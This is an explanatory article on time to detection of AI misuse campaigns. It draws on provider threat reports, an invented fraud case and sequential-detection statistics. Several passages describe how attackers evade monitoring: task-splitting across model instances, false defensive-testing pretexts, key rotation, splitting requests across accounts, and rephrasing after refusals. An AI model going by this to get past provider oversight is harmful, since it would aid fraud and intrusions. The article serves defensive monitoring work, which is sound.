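# Time to detection of AI misuse campaigns by model providers

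## What time to detection means for an AI misuse campaign

Time to detection is the delay between the first request of a misuse campaign and the first alert about it. A misuse campaign is a series of requests to an AI service, by one person or group, that together serve a harmful aim. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and can see, log and end anyone's use of it. Providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbid harmful uses of their models, watch their traffic for such uses and cut off customers who break the rules.

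Sometimes a single request reveals a campaign's aim, and the provider can refuse it immediately. Other campaigns consist almost entirely of requests that anybody might send. Evidence of misuse then builds up only as more requests arrive, and the provider has to read many of them together to notice it.

### A false applicant

In an invented case, two people want a salaried remote job under a false identity. On 2 March 2026 they open an account with a chatbot and ask for the CV of a web developer called Daniel Marsh, with six years' experience and an address in Texas. Two days later they ask for a CV with the same career history under the name Peter Lund. They then ask for cover letters and practice interview answers. A company hires "Marsh", who starts on 6 April, and from then on they ask for help with the work, such as why a page will not refresh or how to word a message to a manager. On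 21 April they ask for a believable explanation to give the IT department for a login from a country where the company has no staff.

None of these requests alone would give a reviewer much reason to step in. Job seekers often ask for CVs, employees who travel have to explain themselves to IT departments, and a recruiter could ask for CVs under two names. The requests look suspicious only together, because one account is using the same career under two names and pairing a Texas address with a foreign login.

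Most of the recorded activity in a fraudulent employment scheme is somebody doing a programming job with a lot of AI help. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts whose behaviour resembled known North Korean schemes. Their users generated CVs, cover letters and interview answers, and later code, messages to colleagues and excuses for avoiding video calls. Anthropic (2025) found a similar network on Claude, where 61% of the activity was front-end web development, 26% general programming, 10% interview preparation and 3% back-end development. About 80% of the use was consistent with a job already under way.

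Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, use the OpenAI case to argue that misuse can't be detected from individual prompts, and that a defender must reason over a user's past requests. This seems right for the false applicant, but it is too strong as a general claim because some campaigns do contain damning requests (an extortionist in Anthropic's report had Claude write the ransom notes). Other requests are ambiguous, as the false applicant's were. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, point out that a user who has Claude click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

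### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider records use by account. For a private user, the account is a login. A business that builds a model into its own software has an organisation account with an API key, a secret string that its programs send with every request. Within each account, the provider divides use into sessions. A session is one continuous conversation or one run of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself.

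OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) shows roughly what a provider holds on a private user. The company collects content, meaning prompts and uploaded files. It also collects metadata, which is information about the requests and the person sending them, including name, payment details, network address, device, browser, and the date and time of each request. For API customers, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are models that score a request, answer or session for signs of misuse.

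Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare it with earlier ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both came to regard this as a problem in 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the same reason for storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. Each company has designed a system in which software looks for patterns in content that the customer stores and controls.

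Accounts also don't correspond neatly to people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an account that investigators believed several operators had shared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used a victim's account through a stolen API key for about three weeks. Proxy networks resell or relay access to a model through many accounts, which hides the real users.

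A provider sees very little of what happens outside its own platform. It does not know whether the pair sent off the CV, whether anyone hired Marsh, or where the salary goes. In another case, a user debugged surveillance software with ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it could not see "whether, how or where this code may have been deployed". In the employment case, OpenAI saw "only a small portion" of the activity.

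### The clock

Suppose the pair in the invented campaign send 100 requests before the job starts and 40 every weekday after that, and the job pays $500 a weekday. On 11 May they open a second account and divide the work between the two. A week later, an automated check of whole account histories raises an alert on the older account. An investigator reads the history and confirms the misuse, and the provider bans the account, which means closing it and refusing further requests from it. The second account keeps working for another week, until the investigator links it to the first through a shared payment card. On the evening of 3 June, the pair regain access with a new card and name.

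| Point on the clock | Date | Days since first request | Requests so far | Wages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair send their first request | 2 March | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| The recorded evidence would suffice | 21 April | 50 | 580 | $6,000 |
| The monitor raises the first alert | 18 May | 77 | 1,340 | $15,500 |
| An investigator confirms the misuse | 21 May | 80 | 1,460 | $17,000 |
| The provider bans the first account | 22 May | 81 | 1,500 | $17,500 |
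| The provider bans the second account | 29 May | 88 | 1,700 | $20,000 |
| The pair return under a new account | 3 June | 93 | 1,700 | $21,500 |

Time to detection runs from the first request to the first alert, which here is 77 days. Time to containment runs from the first request until the provider has cut off all the campaign's known access, which takes 88 days. Return time runs from a ban until the same people regain access. Here it is five days, counted from the ban that shut them out. Containment covers only known access, so if the pair had a third account that nobody found, the provider would still record 88 days.

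The records contained enough evidence to be sure of the misuse only after the first 50 of the 77 days, and nobody put that evidence together for the remaining 27. A better monitor working from the same records can shorten only those 27 days, because even a perfect reader could not have been sure any earlier.

Cutting into the first 50 requires evidence from another source. Anthropic first found the North Korean job-fraud accounts through public reporting, and found more through private exchanges of intelligence. In another case, its automated systems banned two of four accounts on the day a North Korean malware group created them, before the group had sent any prompts. The group was using network addresses and domains that outside researchers had already tied to it. Such evidence can be sufficient before the measured time to detection begins.

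The date on which the evidence "would suffice" is also less exact than it looks in the table. It depends on the false positive rate the provider will accept, which is the share of harmless requests, sessions or accounts that a monitor wrongly flags. A provider willing to flag many innocent recruiters could act on 4 March, when the second name appears. One that accepts fewer false positives might wait for another cover story in May. The date also depends on which records the provider still has. If the pair had used an API with 30-day logs, both CVs would have been gone by 3 April, well before the question about the foreign login, so the logs would never have held the contradictory evidence all at once.

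The alert can come from people as well as software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as places where cases start. It describes the company's work as a sequence: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. That sequence begins at the alert, so it does not include the first eleven weeks of the Marsh campaign.

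A campaign may continue after the provider detects it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* dates detection to mid-September 2025 and says investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. Banned users can also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by a probably Russian influence operation. Ban totals are therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but one campaign can use dozens of accounts, and many banned accounts may not belong to any campaign.

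Two other measures are easy to confuse with time to detection. Dwell time, a network security term, is the number of days an intruder is in a computer system before being detected. An observation window is the period for which a report counts activity. If the provider wrote up the Marsh case from the last 30 days of logs, a reader might think the campaign lasted a month, even though the pair had access for 88 days.

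### Days, requests and harm

The table gives the same delay as 77 days, 1,340 requests or $15,500 in harm. Days are the easiest to report. The number of requests shows how much evidence the provider missed and how much help the model gave. People ultimately care about harm, but a provider can rarely measure it because most of it happens where the provider cannot see.

The same delay in time can cover very different numbers of requests, depending on how fast the user sends them. Marsh takes eleven weeks to reach 1,340 requests, while an agent that sends one a second takes 22 minutes. A provider that checks its records once a night can fall about 40 requests behind Marsh and 86,400 behind the agent. A monitor that works continuously but needs 500 requests before the pattern is clear would catch the agent in under nine minutes and Marsh on 17 April, day 46. Which monitor is faster therefore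 depends on the user and on whether the delay is measured in time or requests.

Researchers who test monitors on agents tend not to measure time to detection in calendar time. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of attacker turns before the monitor flags a harmful one, with a score of zero if the monitor stops the first harmful turn. The paper also labels the stage an attack has reached, such as gaining access or carrying out the break-in, which serves as a rough measure of harm.

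The researchers score a campaign that the monitor never flags as if detection took the full length of the agent's run. Such campaigns have no time to detection, and leaving them out of the average would make a poor monitor look quick. The researchers also report campaign recall, the share of harmful campaigns in which the monitor flags at least one request, and the delay means little without it.

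The harm from a misuse campaign can begin weeks after the first request or almost immediately. Marsh costs employers nothing for the first 35 days and 100 requests, then $500 each weekday, leaving aside anything a false employee might copy from the company's systems. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure, and also a malware developer whose programs appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code. A provider that caught the developer within a day would have a short time to detection but might still be too late for the first victims.

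Harm can also continue after containment. The pair send no requests between 29 May and 3 June, but the wages keep accumulating because a ban from the model doesn't end the job, which only the employer can do.

### Blocking requests and finding campaigns

A provider can block a request before the answer reaches the user, or it can find the campaign later in stored records and close the accounts. Classifiers do most of the blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several that run during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.

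When blocking works, there is no delay and the user gets nothing harmful from that request. But the system has to decide almost immediately, for every customer, usually from very little context. A classifier that wrongly refused one harmless request in a thousand would refuse a thousand in every million. It could stop Marsh on 2 March only by also refusing to help other people with their CVs.

Searching afterwards allows more time and far more context. Anthropic's staff use software that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see an account's overall behaviour. They also compare bursts of activity with an account's usual pattern and check their records against outside reports. In the system Sumers and colleagues describe, people review suspicious users and then warn or ban them. But by then the model has already answered. By 18 May Marsh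 has the CV, the job and six weeks of finished work, and the provider cannot take any of it back.

Providers use both classifiers and investigators because a campaign like Marsh's passes through the classifiers, while a request for working malware can do damage long before an investigator reviews it. What investigators find also improves the blocking. After the extortion case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity, which may help it stop the next such group much earlier.

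A stateful monitor combines the two approaches by judging each new request together with earlier ones. Brown and colleagues built one in 2026 that can compare a request with related ones from other accounts and refuse it before the model answers. They argue that a monitor must identify misuse in real time because otherwise the attack succeeds. That is persuasive for break-ins like one in Anthropic's 2026 report, where the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. For a false employee who is paid weekly, an alert the next morning would be nearly as useful as one in real time.

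## How long campaigns ran in published misuse reports

Most public evidence on how long misuse campaigns last comes from threat reports, in which providers describe campaigns they have found and shut down. Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* in August 2025, a report on a single espionage campaign in November 2025, and a much longer report in September 2026 on campaigns it had stopped since December 2025. OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. Recent ones include *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026).

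These reports describe what users did in detail but give little information about timing. The campaign lengths that companies do report vary widely. Anthropic's 2025 cases include a North Korean malware group that lost two of its accounts on the day it opened them, and intruders who targeted Vietnamese infrastructure for nine months.

The table below gives the dates for twelve campaigns. The first comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, the last from OpenAI's August 2026 report, and the other ten from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Labels such as GTG-1002 are Anthropic's names for groups it has seen misusing AI (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). A dash means the company doesn't give the information.

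| Campaign | First use of the model | First signal | Ban | Stated length | How the provider found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations (GTG-1002) | – | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | – | Internal detection |
| Network of fake news sites (GTG-54002) | – | Possibly 11 September 2025 | – | – | Investigation of influence operations |
| Articles for Russian state media (GTG-24015) | – | – | – | – | Internal detection |
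| Data theft and extortion (GTG-50014) | – | – | – | About three weeks on one stolen key | – |
| Hacktivist attacks on political parties (GTG-50029) | Spring 2026 | – | – | A month | – |
| Avian influenza research | – | May 2026 | – | Several weeks | – |
| Platform serving virologists | – | May 2026 | May 2026 | – | A classifier blocked a request |
| Drone-swarm software (GTG-27005) | Mid-May 2026 | – | – | – | Internal investigation |
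| Social media surveillance (GTG-54009) | – | – | June 2026 | – | – |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | – | – | – | – | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner |
| Political posts in Kenya (GTG-54004) | – | – | – | – | Tip from OpenAI |
| Promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | – | – | Shortly before 25 August 2026 | – | Investigation of AI-generated posts |

No campaign in the table has both a start date and a date for the first signal, so the time to detection cannot be calculated for any of them. The available dates only set limits on it.

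### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic published a whole report on GTG-1002, so the case is a good test of how much a provider will disclose about a single campaign. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it concluded was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

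The attackers had written software that ran most of the campaign. An operator entered a target, and the software split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server, testing a password or extracting data. It sent these jobs to separate instances of Claude and stored the overall plan elsewhere. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing.

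Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, copying the contents and sorting them by intelligence value, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

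Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't explain which pattern raised the alert. The volume of activity may have helped, since at its peak the campaign ran at several operations a second, faster than a human user could type.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown. It was probably at least several days, since Claude continued its work across sessions several days apart. Detection seems to have come too late for some victims. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had handed their access to other teams after the first intrusions met their intelligence goals, and banning Claude accounts could not undo that.

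The ten-day investigation was also long compared with the attacks. Going by the two examples, Claude needed three to ten hours for the main steps between a first scan and a sorted copy of a database, not counting time spent moving through the victim's network. Even at the slower pace, an account not found until the tenth day could have had time for two dozen such sequences. In practice the attackers would have managed fewer, because Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

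The November report gives outsiders too little to check. It doesn't name the victims, give the number of accounts, or include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses, domains and file signatures that other defenders can search for in their own records. A company that suspected GTG-1002 of attacking it could not have used the report to find out. There are some good reasons for this. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces, and Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities privately. But the report could have given a start date, at least to the nearest week, without identifying anyone.

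Anthropic was more open in 2026. For a network of fraudulent dating apps, it lists domains, a proxy server's address and app package names. For GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, it names the malware and cites a July 2026 Microsoft report describing the same method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi. Outsiders can check many of these details.

The new indicators don't settle the older case, because the 2026 report mentions GTG-1002 only as an earlier group that had built its own attack software. They also don't help much with measuring delay, because domain registration dates are public but only the provider knows when the first request reached the model. The account of the GTG-20006 case includes pages of technical detail but no start date or ban date.

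### What the dates allow

Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity in the September 2026 report between December 2025 and August 2026. Each ban should therefore fall between 1 December 2025 and 31 August 2026, which narrows some of the gaps.

In the fake-news network GTG-54002, an account linked to a French advertising agency used Claude to rewrite news stories for about 70 invented news sites. Anthropic dates signs of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The earliest possible ban date is 1 December 2025, so the campaign ran for at least 81 days. The latest possible ban date is 354 days after the articles.

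Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether its staff noticed the articles that day or found them later and worked out the date. If they noticed that day, at least 81 days passed between the first signal and the ban. Either way, the network kept its access to Claude for at least 81 days after publishing the articles, so time to containment was at least that long, assuming Claude helped write them. It was probably longer, because the network registered its domains in mid-2025 and created most of its fake commenters in June and July.

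Anthropic nevertheless says it disrupted the operation "early", meaning before the sites had built a real audience, though they had already published at least 8,913 articles. A campaign that has run for months can apparently still count as caught early if it has had little effect.

GTG-24015 was a group of four accounts that produced material for Russian state media. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. If Claude helped with those claims, the editor had access for at least 64 days after the election, through 1 December.

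In the drone-swarm project, GTG-27005, a small team in Russia used Claude to write software for attack drones, including code that would let a drone choose a target and detonate without a person's approval. The team began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had stopped it by the end of August. The campaign therefore lasted at most 108 days, counting from 15 May to 31 August.

Time to detection in this case was also at most 108 days, because the alert must have come before the ban. The fake-news network kept its access for at least 81 days but may have been detected sooner. Anthropic might have had its first alert in the first week and spent the rest of the time investigating.

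The drone project also shows why account age is a poor substitute for campaign length. The team had created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, months before the project started, and used eight of the nine only for ordinary freelance work. Counting from account creation would have added months of harmless programming to the delay.

The lengths of the two cases with stolen keys are stated, but they are also hard to interpret. GTG-50014 consisted of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. They used one victim's API key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. The whole campaign must have lasted longer, because the attackers were already using other access to run attacks when they stole the key and switched to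 it. Anthropic doesn't say why they stopped using the key after three weeks. Anthropic may have disabled it, the owner may have replaced it, or the attackers may have chosen to stop using it.

Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in one intrusion went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A program rotated requests among the keys so that the requests blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. This probably delays detection a good deal, because the provider sees an established customer with a normal history, and the misuse is only part of that customer's traffic.

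The length of the avian influenza case is known less precisely. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the US had spent "several weeks" using Claude to plan and analyse work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. If "several" means at least three, the activity lasted at least 21 days. The researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages, which implies at least about 1,000 requests.

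Whether this was a misuse campaign is debatable. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm, and the same work could help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain. But the researcher hid their location to get around Anthropic's ban on use from that region. The delay also mattered less than its length suggests, because classifiers blocked high-risk biology on the stronger models, which limited the researcher to the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

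Readers can sometimes estimate the number of requests in a campaign even when the report gives no dates. In GTG-54006, a person in rural Bangladesh whom Anthropic does not identify wrote a program that asked Claude for false news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which amounts to at least 100 batches. The operator spread them over 29 accounts, an average of at least three batches each. One hundred batches would have taken over three months at one a day, or less than a week at one an hour.

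Apart from GTG-1002, the platform serving virologists is the only case with dates for both the first signal and the ban. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic then investigated and banned the associated accounts. This all happened in May 2026, so the ban came at most 30 days after the first signal, although the operator was back within days. Nobody outside the company knows how long the platform had been running before that request.

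OpenAI's reports allow only looser limits on how long campaigns ran. The accounts in the August 2026 case promoted a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute, whose website dates from February 2025. OpenAI announced the bans on 25 August 2026, so the promotion can't have lasted more than 570 days, counting from 1 February. OpenAI's investigators were examining the website by 17 July, 39 days before publication, but the company doesn't give the date of the bans, saying only that it banned the accounts "recently".

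OpenAI's October report covers an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to place articles in real publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates the earliest article OpenAI identified to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. The two are at least 427 days apart, counting from July 31 to October 1. But these are publication dates. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and prepare pitches to editors, and they could have started using it long after the first article appeared. The latest article came out no more than a week before OpenAI's report, so either OpenAI banned the operators shortly before the report or articles continued to appear after the ban.

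### How the campaigns came to light

The nine influence operations in the September 2026 report offer the best comparison of internal detection with outside tips, because Anthropic says how it found each one. It found seven through its own work, crediting "internal detections" for two and investigations for five. The leads for the other two came from outside the company.

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, Central African Republic, produced daily material for a radio station. Most of it read like the work of a local journalist, and Claude had no way to identify who was paying for the station. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group, had found that Wagner created and funded the station. A tip from the project prompted Anthropic's review, and the project's reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

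The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform after it had acted against them. Anthropic looked for related activity and found an account generating political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The same user ran an almost identical operation for shops and consumer brands. Without the political posts, or the knowledge that OpenAI had already acted against these users, the activity would have looked a lot like ordinary marketing.

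The two tips revealed campaigns of very different importance. Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. Of the eight operations it rated, the Central African one scored highest, at four, and the Kenyan one lowest, at one. Anthropic's monitoring had evidently not detected either campaign before the tips, even though the Central African one was reaching people by radio every day.

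Information also passes from Anthropic to OpenAI, which used Anthropic's public reporting in 2025 to connect an operation to people whose activity it had disrupted the year before. These exchanges matter because the same people often use several providers. Anthropic linked the Central African account to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business, and OpenAI found signs of a connection to the same organisation in a Latin American campaign it described in October 2026. When a campaign uses several providers, each company can time only the part that involves its own models.

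Campaigns found through tips had probably been running longer than those found internally, since they had already got past the provider's monitoring, but the September report doesn't date either tip, so it can't confirm this. The two categories also overlap. Anthropic describes its work on the Kenyan case as an internal investigation that followed a tip, and some of the five other investigations may have started from a news story or a conversation with another company. The share that depended on outside help is therefore at least two in nine.

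OpenAI's February 2026 report describes scammers in Cambodia who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. The FBI had published a warning about the scheme in August 2025. OpenAI gives no date for its ban, so it may have acted before the warning, because of it, or months afterwards.

A model's refusals could also give providers early signs of misuse, but providers do not seem to act on all of them. In the same February report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The account was therefore still open some time after a request that plainly revealed what the user was doing.

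Anthropic reports a similar case involving GTG-14021, a cluster of accounts linked to Chinese police and security offices. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly. If a clear refusal counted as the first alert, time to detection in the first case would be short, and the remaining delay would be the time the provider took to respond.

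### Why these figures are not a median

The stated lengths (three weeks, several weeks, a month, nine months) do not show that a typical campaign lasts about a month, mainly because threat reports include only campaigns that the provider has caught. Campaigns that nobody has noticed have no recorded length, and they may include the longest.

Even among campaigns that the provider will eventually catch, those that take longest to detect are missing from a report because they have not been found yet. Suppose ten campaigns begin on the same day and the provider finds one every 10 days, the last on day 100. The median time to detection is 55 days, but a report published on day 50 can include only the first five campaigns, whose median is 30. Statisticians call this right truncation. It also applies to the drone-swarm project, which began in mid-May 2026 and could appear in a report on bans up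 to August only if Anthropic stopped it within 108 days.

The companies also choose which of the campaigns they caught to describe. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. The report describes about three dozen, excluding distillation campaigns, in which rival developers copied Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse alone between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI is selective too. Its August and October reports and its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describe five influence operations in total.

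It isn't clear whether companies' choice of which cases to publish makes campaigns look longer or shorter than they typically are. A long campaign leaves more to write about, and companies choose cases partly for the damage they did, so the published ones may have run longer than most. Many of the 832 accounts could have lasted only a few hours. But a provider has little reason to publicize a campaign that it missed for two years. Anthropic's frankness about its failures in the Chinese police case is some evidence against the more cynical view that providers hide such cases, but they still have an incentive to do so.

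Some of the periods in the reports cover only the time that investigators examined. Anthropic's investigators looked at the fraudulent dating apps over two weeks in April 2026. During those weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The operator had already built more than 20 apps, recruited gig workers and designed software to hide features from app-store reviewers, which suggests the scheme was well under way before the two weeks began. Similarly, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity and found about 35 biological research efforts at what it calls adversarial state institutions.

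Providers do not always give a start date, and when they do, it is the date of the earliest request that investigators found and connected to the campaign. The true start was earlier if the same people had a previous account that nobody linked to them, or if the provider had already deleted the oldest records. Either gap makes the campaign look shorter than it was.

The published lengths can't be meaningfully averaged, because truncation, observation windows and late start dates all shorten the apparent delay, while the choice of notable cases may lengthen it. They do show that some campaigns have kept their access for weeks or months, even with the most conspicuous kinds of misuse, such as breaking into computer systems, and even at companies that were actively looking for misuse.

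No provider appears to regularly publish a figure for time to detection, and the September 2026 report does not contain one. Anthropic could probably produce a rough figure quite easily. It has summarised the activity of each of the 832 accounts in its cyber dataset, and it presumably knows when each one sent its first request and when it lost access. Outsiders would learn more from the median time between those two dates than from another dozen case studies.

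The figure would still measure accounts rather than campaigns, and the difference can be large. The operator in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts, so the statistics would count 29 fairly quick detections instead of one slow one.

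## How fast weak signals can add up to an alarm

Published cases show how long some campaigns kept their access, but not how quickly a provider could have noticed them. Sequential detection, a branch of statistics, gives part of the answer. It covers how soon an observer can raise an alarm, without too many false ones, when evidence arrives one piece at a time.

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of a campaign's requests. If one request in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, a single flag is very weak evidence, because about 1,999 of every 2,000 flags fall on innocent users. But 20 flags in an account's last 400 requests are hard to attribute to chance, because an ordinary account would average about four. A provider can therefore build a reliable alarm from a poor classifier by counting each account's flags for long enough, and it can estimate how long that takes.

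### Keeping a running total

The standard way to weigh an observation is the log-likelihood ratio, log(f1/f0), where f1 is the probability of the observation if the request comes from a campaign, f0 is its probability in ordinary use, and log is the natural logarithm. Campaign requests are flagged five times as often as ordinary ones, so a flag scores log(0.05/0.01), or 1.61. An unflagged request scores log(0.95/0.99), or −0.041, so 39 of them cancel one flag.

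If the requests are independent, the provider can add the scores. A total of 4.6 means the whole record is about 100 times as probable under campaign use as under ordinary use.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald used this idea to build his sequential test. The observer adds up the scores and stops when the total reaches an upper threshold, which here means "campaign", or a lower one, which means "ordinary use". The test works well for something that stays the same, such as a batch of goods that is either sound or faulty, but accounts can change. A business may use its API key honestly for a year before somebody steals it. If the provider kept adding scores all that time, 10,000 ordinary requests would bring the total down to about −247, and the thief could then send roughly 6,000 requests before the total returned to zero.

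E. S. Page fixed this in 1954 with the CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which never lets the total fall below zero:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + log(f1/f0))

Here W(t) is the total after request t, W starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long honest history no longer offsets the thief's later suspicious requests. The rule is equivalent to a series of Wald tests with the lower threshold at zero, each ending in an alarm or a restart.

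*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) contrasts Page's rule with the older Shewhart control chart, which compares each measurement with fixed limits and ignores earlier measurements. The chart is simple but can be very slow to reveal a small change. A classifier that judges every request separately has the same weakness.

### False alarms and delay

In ordinary use the total tends to fall, by about 0.025 per request in this example, so it stays near zero unless a chance run of flags raises it. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the mean number of requests between false alarms is at least e^h, so raising h by 2.3 makes this minimum about ten times larger.

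Once a campaign starts, the total tends to rise. Its average gain per request is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(f1,f0), which measures how different campaign traffic looks from ordinary traffic. For this classifier,

D = 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.041

The total rises by an average of D per request and must reach h to trigger an alarm, so the mean delay is roughly h/D requests. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises h by about 2.3, which adds only about 56 requests when D is 0.041. Halving D, the average evidence from each request, doubles the delay.

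In 1971 Gary Lorden studied how quickly any rule could detect a change from the same flags, assuming that observations are independent and both patterns are known. He compared rules by their worst-case delay, which is the longest average delay over every possible starting point and every possible history before it. When γ is large, no rule that averages at least γ requests between false alarms can have a worst-case delay much below log(γ)/D, and Page's rule comes close to that limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that Page's rule has the shortest worst-case delay among these rules for any γ of at least one. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) presents both results.

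Lorden's worst case fits misuse quite well, though it may look too pessimistic. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe later work by Moustakides showing that this worst case equals the delay caused by an adversary who sees everything the monitor sees and begins at the worst moment for the monitor. For Page's rule, that moment is when the total is zero. The total is usually near zero anyway, so an attacker gains very little by timing the start.

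Once a provider uses Page's rule, a better method of adding up the signals won't speed up detection much. To detect misuse much sooner, the provider needs a better classifier, other kinds of evidence, or a way to combine evidence from several accounts.

### A worked example

If the provider will accept one false alarm per 100 million requests, e^h is 100 million and h is about 18.4. Dividing h by 0.0413 gives a mean delay of about 446 requests.

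Counting flags gives the same answer. On average, 450 campaign requests include 22.5 flagged requests, which add 36.2 to the total, and 427.5 unflagged ones, which subtract 17.6. The result is 18.6, just past the threshold.

The figure is somewhat conservative, because e^h is only a lower limit on the time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) gives sharper formulas, under which an h of 18.4 would produce a false alarm only about once in four billion requests. The provider could lower h to 14.7, still have one false alarm per 100 million requests, and cut the mean delay to about 330 requests. The formulas ignore how far the last flag carries the total past the threshold, but correcting for that changes the delay by only a few requests. The figures below use the simpler threshold of 18.4 unless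 otherwise noted.

The delay also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 180 requests, so roughly two in three campaigns would set off the alarm between their 260th and 630th request.

The next table shows how the delay depends on the classifier, which still flags 1% of ordinary requests. The last two columns convert the delay into time for an agent that sends one request a second and for a person who sends 40 requests each working day, as the false applicant did after being hired.

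| Campaign requests flagged | D | Mean delay in requests | At one a second | At 40 a working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 4,700 | 78 minutes | 118 working days |
| 5% | 0.041 | 450 | 7 minutes | 11 working days |
| 20% | 0.43 | 43 | 43 seconds | 1 working day |

### Splitting and dilution

Now suppose the same people spread their requests evenly over ten accounts, and the provider doesn't link the accounts. It keeps a separate total for each one, and each total takes about 450 requests to reach the alarm level. The campaign can send about 4,500 requests before the average account sets off an alarm.

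The first alert will probably come earlier than that, because any of the ten accounts could get an early run of flags. A rough estimate is a little over 2,000 requests across all ten. But that alert exposes only one account, and the other nine carry on unless an investigator connects them to it.

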